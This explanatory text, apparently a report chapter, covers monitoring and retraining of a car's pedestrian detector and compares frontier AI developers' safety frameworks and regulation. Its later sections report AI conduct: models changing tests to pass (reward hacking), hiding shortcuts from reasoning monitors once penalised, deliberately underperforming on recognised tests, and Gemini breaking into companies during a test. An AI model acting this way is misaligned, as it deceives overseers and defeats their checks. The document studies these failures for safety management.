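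Independent reviewers can challenge a safety case best when they can collect their own evidence. A reviewer who only reads the safety case sees what the team decided to include. With access to the raw results and a small budget for test drives, the reviewer could look for cases the team overlooked, such as partly hidden pedestrians or posters.

Measured indicators provide a check that doesn't depend on how persuasive the safety argument is. If the team has specified that the car may brake unnecessarily at most once in 100,000 km, three such events in the first 50,000 km count against the claim that it meets this limit. After release, safety performance indicators extend this check to customers' cars. But they can't reveal a problem that nobody measures. A car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian may leave no record if the driver brakes in time.

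## What has to be planned for operation, retraining and retirement?

Whether a car records a pedestrian it failed to detect depends on decisions engineers make years before the car is sold. Recording requires memory to hold a few seconds of video, a rule for when to save it, a connection to send it to the carmaker and the owner's consent. After release, the carmaker can still add the rule in a software update, but it can't easily add the memory.

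The detector's surroundings also change. People start to carry things that nobody carried when the team recorded its data. Stones chip the windscreen in front of the camera, and a workshop that replaces the glass may refit the camera at a slightly different angle. A driver whose car has twice braked in time may start to watch the road less closely, although the safety case assumes an attentive driver. The company will probably replace the detector several times during the car's life, so the plan for operation also has to cover further development.

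### Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO covers this phase in clause 14, which takes up about ten pages of the August 2024 draft. Its headings set out the following activities:

1. Assess the risk from the AI system during operation and plan the safety activities for that phase.
2. Re-evaluate the assurance argument continually and periodically.
3. Put measures in place during operation, both technical ones and guidance that helps users avoid misuse.
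4. Collect field data.
5. Evaluate the risk that the data reveals.
6. Choose countermeasures.
7. If the countermeasure is a new model, retrain, revalidate, re-approve and redeploy it.

The periodic re-evaluation matters because some assumptions fail without causing an incident. For the pedestrian detector, someone might ask the owner of each assumption every six months whether it still holds, since the brake team, for example, may have changed a supplier.

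Some technical measures run in the vehicle itself. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes the "robot monitor" of the robotaxi company Zoox, which maintains an overall assessment of the health of the vehicle's hardware and software. A simpler monitor for the braking system could compare the sharpness of current camera images with the sharpness of images from the car's first month.

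Field data is biased because cars save video only of the kinds of situations that somebody anticipated. A rule that saves video whenever the driver brakes hard will miss a near-collision in which the pedestrian jumped out of the way and the driver did not brake hard. The plan should therefore also require cars to save some video at random, even though most of it will show nothing of interest.

Retraining is only one possible countermeasure. If the detector misses people because workshops refit cameras badly, the carmaker needs to give the workshops better instructions, and a new model might hide the problem without solving it. If retraining is the right response, the four steps in the last item should stay separate, so that a model that passes its tests still needs a release decision before it goes into customers' cars.

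### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The detector's average accuracy, for example, becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone connects it to a claim and decides which value would contradict that claim.

The indicators below are invented for the braking system.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Decision after a breach |
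|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses few enough pedestrians | Driver brakes hard for an object that the radar reported and the detector did not | 6 events a month in one city, where 2 are normal | Two people review the videos within three working days |
| It rarely reports people who aren't there | Unnecessary hard braking | 1 in 100,000 km | Stop distributing the current version |
| The camera sees clearly | Share of images rejected as blurred | Twice the car's own average over four weeks | Ask the owner to have the camera checked |
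| The driver is attentive | Typical time between a collision warning and the driver's braking | 20% longer than in the first three months | Vehicle team re-examines the hazard ratings |

Teams are more likely to leave the last column blank than any other. If it is blank when a threshold is breached, they end up meeting to discuss whether the threshold was right.

A lower alarm threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose a city normally averages two events a month and the events are independent. With a threshold of six, chance alone will trigger an alarm in about 1.7% of months, so a carmaker that watches 60 cities will get about one false alarm a month. If the true rate in a city triples, the count reaches six in only 55% of months, so the problem may go unnoticed for a while. Lowering the threshold to four raises the monthly chance of detection to 85%, but it also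 causes eight or nine false alarms a month across the 60 cities. The right choice depends mainly on how many videos the reviewers can watch.

Engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, which count precursors such as near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two leading indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, to the UN's working group on automated driving (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The researchers used SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

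These are good scores, but they come from human drivers, and an automated system may fail when the distance to the vehicle ahead is normal. Crashes are also so rare that most alarms from either indicator would come from harmless driving. The indicators are better suited to comparing two versions of a system over millions of kilometres than to judging a single trip.

Lagging indicators have a different weakness. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that these counts don't show which system is safer, because a company whose cars drive more has more opportunities to crash. Several reports may also describe the same crash, and some companies learn more about their cars' crashes than others do. A crash-based indicator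 therefore also needs the distance driven, preferably split by road type and time of day.

### What the UN rules require after approval

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make it a legal duty to monitor automated driving systems, such as the one in a driverless taxi. Manufacturers must report safety-related incidents and system failures to the authorities, according to Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths.

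The two kinds of report are occurrence reports, which cover particular events, and periodic reports, which cover the fleet's performance over a longer time. The rules also divide reportable events into "significant" and "critical" occurrences. In the draft from early 2026, an event could qualify if someone needed medical attention or the vehicle had to be towed away.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, objected to both thresholds. It argued that buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as receiving medical attention, and that an automated car may need towing after a minor bump that damages a sensor. It wanted the thresholds from NHTSA's order instead, since its members already have the infrastructure to report under that order. The June 2025 version of the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes.

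The bandage example is fair, though a few unnecessary reports do less harm than a missing one. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed more objective criteria, including thresholds for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Delta-V works well for crashes between cars but poorly for crashes with pedestrians. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 30 km/h slows by only about 1.2 km/h. A rule based on delta-V therefore needs a separate criterion for pedestrians.

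A problem can also be reportable without a crash. Under a proposed reading in the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reportable problems include deviations, degradations and performance limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared operating conditions and present an unreasonable risk. Under that reading, a taxi company that discovers its cars often overlook one kind of pedestrian would have to report this even if no one has been hurt.

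The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which manufacturers analyse every occurrence but may conclude that no corrective action is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers could also close an occurrence without carrying out every action they had identified, after weighing the consequences against the impact of a change. This flexibility is sensible for a learned model, since each retraining can introduce new errors. It also makes it easy for a manufacturer to clear a backlog, so an auditor should read the reasons for closing occurrences as carefully as the reasons for tailoring.

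The reporting system still has gaps. The United Kingdom found that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and that the reporting templates contain undefined units and missing rows. The Commission proposes, among other changes, an explicit link from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without this link, an authority could collect reports without ever reconsidering the approval it granted. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, that would give authorities 14 days to enter information about remedial action in a shared database. Other countries would then learn about a problem before it appears on their own roads.

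GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance document submitted to WP.29 in November 2026 has a part on monitoring after deployment. A new series of workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October, and manufacturers will probably raise many of these questions there.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources.

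The provider describes all this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must be ready before the system goes on sale. The Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal replaced the template with guidance. Companies that already monitor their products under other EU laws, such as medical device makers, can add the AI elements to their existing plans.

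Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, to the AI system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The duties in Article 72, like those in Article 17, don't apply directly to the AI in a car. They are also less closely tied to individual claims than safety performance indicators are. A provider can comply by monitoring overall accuracy, and may then overlook a problem that affects one small group.

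### Approving changes in advance

Monitoring is of limited use if every correction takes a year to approve. Medical device regulation has the most developed answer to this problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In the most common procedure, 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, which is too slow for a company that retrains its model every month.

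A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022. The agency had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, for software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart.

The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

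- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, this might be retraining on scans from more hospitals, or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation with acceptance criteria, and update procedures, including how users will learn about the change.
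- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and why the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining to improve performance, adding sources of the same kind of input, and in some cases extending use to a group of patients on whom there was previously too little data. The device has to keep its intended use. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan could cover retraining the software to give fewer false alarms. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs a new review before claiming this.

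If a new version fails an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer can't relax the criterion. It has to leave the version unreleased or make a new submission. Changing the plan itself normally requires a submission too. The law also prevents small changes from accumulating unnoticed across the market by requiring any company that compares its device with this one in a 510(k) to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under the plan.

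Under a plan, the FDA sees the tests and limits in advance but not the results, so much depends on the manufacturer running the tests properly. Re-approval after every change means that someone independent checks each new version, but it also encourages manufacturers to save up corrections for one large submission, leaving patients exposed to known weaknesses in the meantime. For frequent retraining with an unchanged purpose, the plan is probably safer, as long as its limits apply to each group of patients and not only to the average.

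A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could allow retraining on more kinds of pedestrian, with the same limits on misses and false alarms. It shouldn't cover a new camera or hands-free driving, because these change the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. Similarly, the EU AI Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale changes in ways that the provider determined in advance and included in the initial assessment. The question is still open in vehicle regulation. The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would spare authorities from reapproving each updated model, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow small adjustments to the operating conditions without full recertification.

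### One change, from field signal to rollout

Suppose the carmaker has sold 200,000 cars with the emergency braking system and also runs 300 driverless taxis with the same detector. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

In one city, drivers braked hard seven times in October for objects that the radar reported and the detector did not, which is above the threshold of six. Two reviewers watch the videos and find that five show food couriers on foot, seen from behind at dusk, with large box-shaped bags that hide their heads and shoulders.

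In triage, the team classifies the problem as a functional insufficiency, not a fault, because the cameras passed their self-tests and the cars were running the released software. Five videos are too few to estimate a rate, so the team sends out test cars, which record 1,500 couriers in two weeks. The detector misses 24 of them, or 1.6%, which disproves the claim in the safety case that it misses at most 0.2% of any group. The safety manager therefore reopens the safety case, and the person who signed the release has to decide what happens to the vehicles already on the road.

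Because the taxis have no driver to correct a missed detection, the company temporarily limits them to 30 km/h after sunset in the districts where couriers work, and reports the problem to the approval authority. Halving the speed from 60 km/h reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter and gives the detector twice as long to detect someone. The extra time may not help much, because the detector can miss a person in every image if it doesn't recognise their shape. If the test drives confirm this, the taxis have to avoid those districts at night.

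The company leaves emergency braking switched on in the private cars, because turning it off wouldn't protect any couriers and would remove the protection for everyone else. The company tells owners about the weakness.

**Retraining.** The analysis traces the misses to the dataset requirements, which listed types of people but not what they carry. The team adds a requirement for images of 800 different people carrying large loads, half of them seen from behind, then collects the images and retrains the detector.

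The retrained model first has to pass a regression test on new data. The testers have recorded 3,000 couriers in towns that the developers didn't use. To show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit of 1 miss in 500, the detector can miss at most one of these couriers. It misses one, so it passes.

The new model does slightly worse on the old test data, missing 10 of 10,000 children where the old model missed 8. The limit is 12, so it still passes. But the testers also compare the models child by child, and find that the new one detects three children the old one missed and misses five the old one detected. Four of those five are standing next to a pram or a suitcase. The new images may have taught the detector to treat a small figure beside a large object as part of the object. The team rejects the model even though it met every limit. They add images of children beside luggage and train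 another model, which passes a test on newly recorded images.

The new model first runs for two weeks in shadow mode, without controlling the brakes. It then goes to 2,000 cars for a month, 20,000 for another month, and finally the whole fleet. The taxis receive it after the first month.

The company writes down in advance what would make it roll back to the old model. In a month, 2,000 cars drive about 2 million km, and the old model would cause about ten unnecessary hard stops over that distance. The company will roll back if the new model causes 18 or more. If the two models are equally good, there is a 1.4% chance of a needless rollback. If the new model causes twice as many unnecessary stops, there is about a 70% chance that it will reach 18 in the first month, and the second stage, which covers ten times the distance, should be enough to detect the difference. The company will also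 roll back after a single collision if the old model, run on the same video, detects the person the new one missed.

Going back to the old model brings back the problem with couriers, so the restriction on the taxis stays in place until the last stage is complete. The engineers also have to check beforehand that the old model still works with the rest of the software, which may have changed since.

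The whole process takes at least four or five months. For most of that time, only the interim restriction protects the couriers from the taxis, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the new model.

### Retirement

A company retires a model when it has replaced it everywhere, when it can no longer support it, or when the risk has become unacceptable. Withdrawing the model from every car is hard because some cars haven't connected to the carmaker for months, and the processors in the oldest ones may be too slow for the new model. The company then has to choose between supporting two models and switching the function off in older cars. If it switches the function off, it has to make sure drivers know, because some rely on it.

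Monitoring gets weaker as a model nears retirement because fewer cars use it. With only 500 cars left on the old model, a serious problem might produce one event in several months, at a time when the cameras are oldest. The plan should set a minimum fleet size below which the company stops relying on field data and either inspects the remaining cars or withdraws the model.

Other products may still depend on a retired model. A second carmaker may have bought the detector, or the hands-free driving team may rely on it in its safety case. If the company used the old model to draft labels for new training images, later models may have learned some of its mistakes. For each model, the configuration record should list every product, dataset and later model that depends on it, so that the company can find them all before ending support.

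Records have to be kept after the model is retired. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Consultation draft Australian Design Rule 107 00 emergency lane keeping systems* quotes an international lane-keeping rule that requires documentation to remain available for at least 10 years after production of the vehicle ends, but the draft does not adopt that requirement. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Many cars stay on the road for more than 10 years, so a carmaker would do better to keep the records until few of the cars remain in use.

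To find out why a car with a learned component didn't brake, an investigator needs not only documents but also the exact parameters, the software that ran them and preferably the same type of processor. The training images are harder to keep, because data protection law limits how long a company may store pictures of identifiable people. If the company must delete the images, it should keep the dataset requirements, the labelling rules and the test results for each group, which at least show what the team knew when it released the model.

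## How do developers of general-purpose AI models manage safety?

The pedestrian detector does one job in one kind of car, under conditions that engineers have listed. A general-purpose model may help one customer with a tax return and another with factory control software, and its developer knows little about either use. Even so, developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, manage safety much as a carmaker does, with company-wide rules and separate evidence for each model.

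A developer's frontier safety framework contains its company-wide rules. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a framework before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind call theirs the Frontier Safety Framework.

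Developers put evidence about a single model in a system card or model report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the safeguards in that model, then assesses three kinds of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation) and the risk of losing control of the model. For each risk, Google describes how harm could occur and compares the model with capability thresholds. The loss-of-control assessment also lists its key assumptions, as a good safety plan for a car would.

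Anthropic publishes system cards too, and adds a risk report that covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. A combined report suits a company whose models share most of their safeguards, but makes it harder to see which evidence applies to which model.

### What differs from product safety

A carmaker rates hazards for a known use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore starts with severe harms. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to them, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. If a model lacks those capabilities, Google considers its risk acceptable without further safeguards.

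This safety case is simple, but it stops holding as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the public log of its policy changes that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Measuring a model's capability is harder than counting the pedestrians a camera system misses. A model that fails to carry out a cyberattack in a test may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time, and an attacker might try harder. Google's testers therefore add tools and computing power to get the best performance they can. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The Gemini report discusses this in a separate part of its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

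The release statistics used for cars don't work for general-purpose models either. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 will probably miss about one in the next 1,000. A model's failure rate before release is a poor predictor of its failure rate afterward, because once one person finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it the same day.

Theft is also a safety problem for frontier models, though not for a pedestrian detector, because someone who steals a frontier model's parameters can remove its safeguards by further training. Google therefore recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds.

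A frontier model can cause harm during training, testing and use inside the company, whereas a car under development can mostly be kept away from the public. For example, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a 2026 test. Developers also use their models to write code and do research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the risk that a model could manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge those successors' safety.

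Developers' safety policies can also change faster than traditional safety standards. ISO published the first two editions of ISO 26262 seven years apart. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To check whether a model complied with the policy, an auditor must first find out which version applied.

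### Where the three companies set their thresholds

Google has two kinds of capability threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Tracked capability levels, which Google introduced in April 2026, are lower and cover significant but less severe harm. One tracked level concerns models that can understand their situation and hide their actions well enough that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

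OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cybersecurity. Only Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory.

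| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Fixed points for assessment | Risk report every 3–6 months; separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Before a new frontier model's first external release; again after a material change | Before external release, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier |
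| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| After a threshold | Company's own planned safeguards, and a published risk analysis | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk; a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |

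Thresholds with similar names can differ greatly. All three companies worry that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, the effective scale of models grows ninefold a year because computing power triples and methods become three times more efficient. Two years of such progress in one year would increase effective scale 81-fold (9 × 9).

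One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. By the same arithmetic, a year at that pace would mean growth of about 59,000 times. OpenAI could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before reaching its own Critical one. However, OpenAI's High threshold is much lower, and a superhuman AI researcher would also count as Critical. Google gives no number for its first level, only AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

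A numerical threshold looks more precise than it is, because researchers would still have to agree on how to measure progress and how much of it to attribute to AI rather than to extra staff or computers. But it at least lets outsiders argue that a company has crossed it.

### A model that staff use before customers do

If each of the three companies finished a coding model on 1 March, gave it to its own engineers that week and started selling it on 1 May, their duties during those two months would differ.

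Google has to complete its capability assessment before 1 May. In principle, it also reviews risky internal uses before they begin, but only for models that have reached one of its thresholds for research or misalignment. Google says it assesses models throughout development, but the only fixed deadline for assessing a new model is its external release. Google could therefore learn in April that it should have reviewed an internal use that began in March.

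Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. If it determined this on 8 March, it could publish the analysis as late as 7 April, after the model had been working for a month. OpenAI's rules also cover agents that only its staff use, if those agents substantially advance the frontier.

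The delay would matter little for a car, because a prototype being tested doesn't help design the next one. For a model that writes much of a company's code, the first month of internal use may be the riskiest, since nobody has much experience with the model yet. A review before internal use would be the closest equivalent of a release decision, and Google's rule for risky internal uses comes closest to such a review.

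### What happened when OpenAI couldn't rule out a threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

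The developer paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and protected the model's parameters more strongly. Automated monitors now read the model's written reasoning wherever it works as an agent, including during training, and can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous actions.

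OpenAI deserves credit for pausing over a result it could not rule out. But the model was already working under controls that the company now considered inadequate, which is a weakness. A model can gain a capability partway through training, so developers need to have controls ready before they know whether they will need them.

Google tries to provide this margin with alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets the team whose model triggered the alert propose changing the threshold, so someone outside the team should approve the change, as with the detector's miss rate.

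### Who decides, and may they point to competitors?

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

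OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that examines the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google doesn't name the people or committees that decide. In its single paragraph on governance, it says that it has clearly allocated responsibilities. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

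None of these arrangements would meet the strictest level of independence in ISO 26262-2. A chief executive is responsible for both the launch and the risk. Somebody has to weigh the two, but an independent assessor should give a written opinion first.

Anthropic's largest change in 2026 was to its commitment to pause when safeguards are inadequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

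Anthropic's new policy allows it to justify proceeding partly on the grounds that competitors' models already pose similar risks. If it does so, it must compare its models with theirs and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Google also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

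Carmakers also judge new systems by comparison, but usually against something society has already accepted, such as a careful human driver. Nobody has accepted the risk from a competitor's newest model. If every developer measures itself against the others, each can conclude that it adds little risk while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's promise to state the absolute risk as well is important because it gives regulators a figure or a judgement to act on.

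The argument about competitors is strongest when a pause would change only who leads. It is weaker for safeguards that cause a few weeks' delay. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any case, but that does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic's plans for improvement are not binding either. It now sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is supposed to cover security, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out in the autumn that the roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

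### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can fulfil these duties. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

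A provider documents both levels of safety management. It writes a Safety and Security Framework for the company and reviews it at least once a year. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally before the model goes on the market. In this report, the provider explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the events in the last column of the detector's safety plan, which reopen each activity.

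The companies' own frameworks don't always cover everything in the code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has no category for manipulation. OpenAI (2026) therefore published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which covers the code's four risks and California's requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's decisions. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents. This keeps the main policy short, but staff have to work with two sets of rules, and someone has to keep them consistent.

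Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist. It focuses on Measure 8.1 as the measure most in need of clarification. Under this measure, a provider must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its framework.

| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder under the code | Nearest equivalent at the carmaker (illustrative) |
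|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board | The board, which approves the risk criteria |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from the models | Head of research or head of product | The owner of the detector |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work | Chief risk officer | The safety department |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit | The functional safety auditor |

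Banks and other companies have long separated the people who take risks from those who monitor the risks and those who audit both groups. The code adopts part of this separation because it requires that the executive in charge of support and monitoring not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.

Safety responsibilities need to be allocated carefully because owning decisions can conflict with monitoring them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer seems to do both. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, which seems to be ownership, and also oversees the policy, makes sure it has enough resources and receives reports of violations, which seem to be monitoring. Anthropic reduces the conflict by giving staff another person to report to, and it commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. A separate head of assurance would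 reduce the conflict further.

Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, in which people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This goes further than Article 17 of the Act, which doesn't mention culture.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that haven't signed the code are subject to the same powers and must show in another way that they comply.

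### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

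California doesn't set the thresholds, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to word them vaguely.

Developers sometimes miss specific safety commitments. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some of its tests had also omitted basic methods of eliciting a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, extended the interval to six months and improved its tracking of compliance. The longer interval may well have produced better tests. Still, outsiders could discuss the change only because the original deadline was specific. They could not have identified a delay if the framework had promised evaluations "as appropriate".

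### What companies report voluntarily

The Hiroshima AI Process, begun under Japan's presidency of the G7, has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports on how companies apply the code. The reporting framework covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, governance and incident management. In 2026 the OECD simplified the framework, added questions to reflect the spread of AI agents and opened it to more kinds of organisation.

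The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025. Under version 2.0, several questions combine checkboxes with a written description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. The OECD will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in a fuller analysis.

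The growth suggests companies see some value in reporting, though the simpler form and wider range of participants may explain part of it. A company could tick the box for external testing after six months of work or after one afternoon. The written answers are more useful, provided someone asks for the supporting documents.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to detect when the model is about to do something harmful or dishonest. The method works only if the model has no incentive to keep its intentions out of this reasoning.

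During training, a model receives a reward for good results, and it may learn to earn the reward by a shortcut. For instance, a coding model might change a test so that its faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google penalised such shortcuts. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

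Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who tracked only the word frequency would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would therefore have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Cheng also quotes a comparable run from Google's report in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions.

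It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. But the mechanism is plausible enough to plan for, and a similar mistake has occurred elsewhere. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood counts at least two independent incidents of this kind at the company.

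In safety management terms, this is a failure of change control. One team sets the reward, and another builds a monitor assuming that the reward does not affect the model's reasoning. The pedestrian detector and the camera team have the same relationship, but here a few lines in a training script can break the assumption without anything looking wrong in the finished model.

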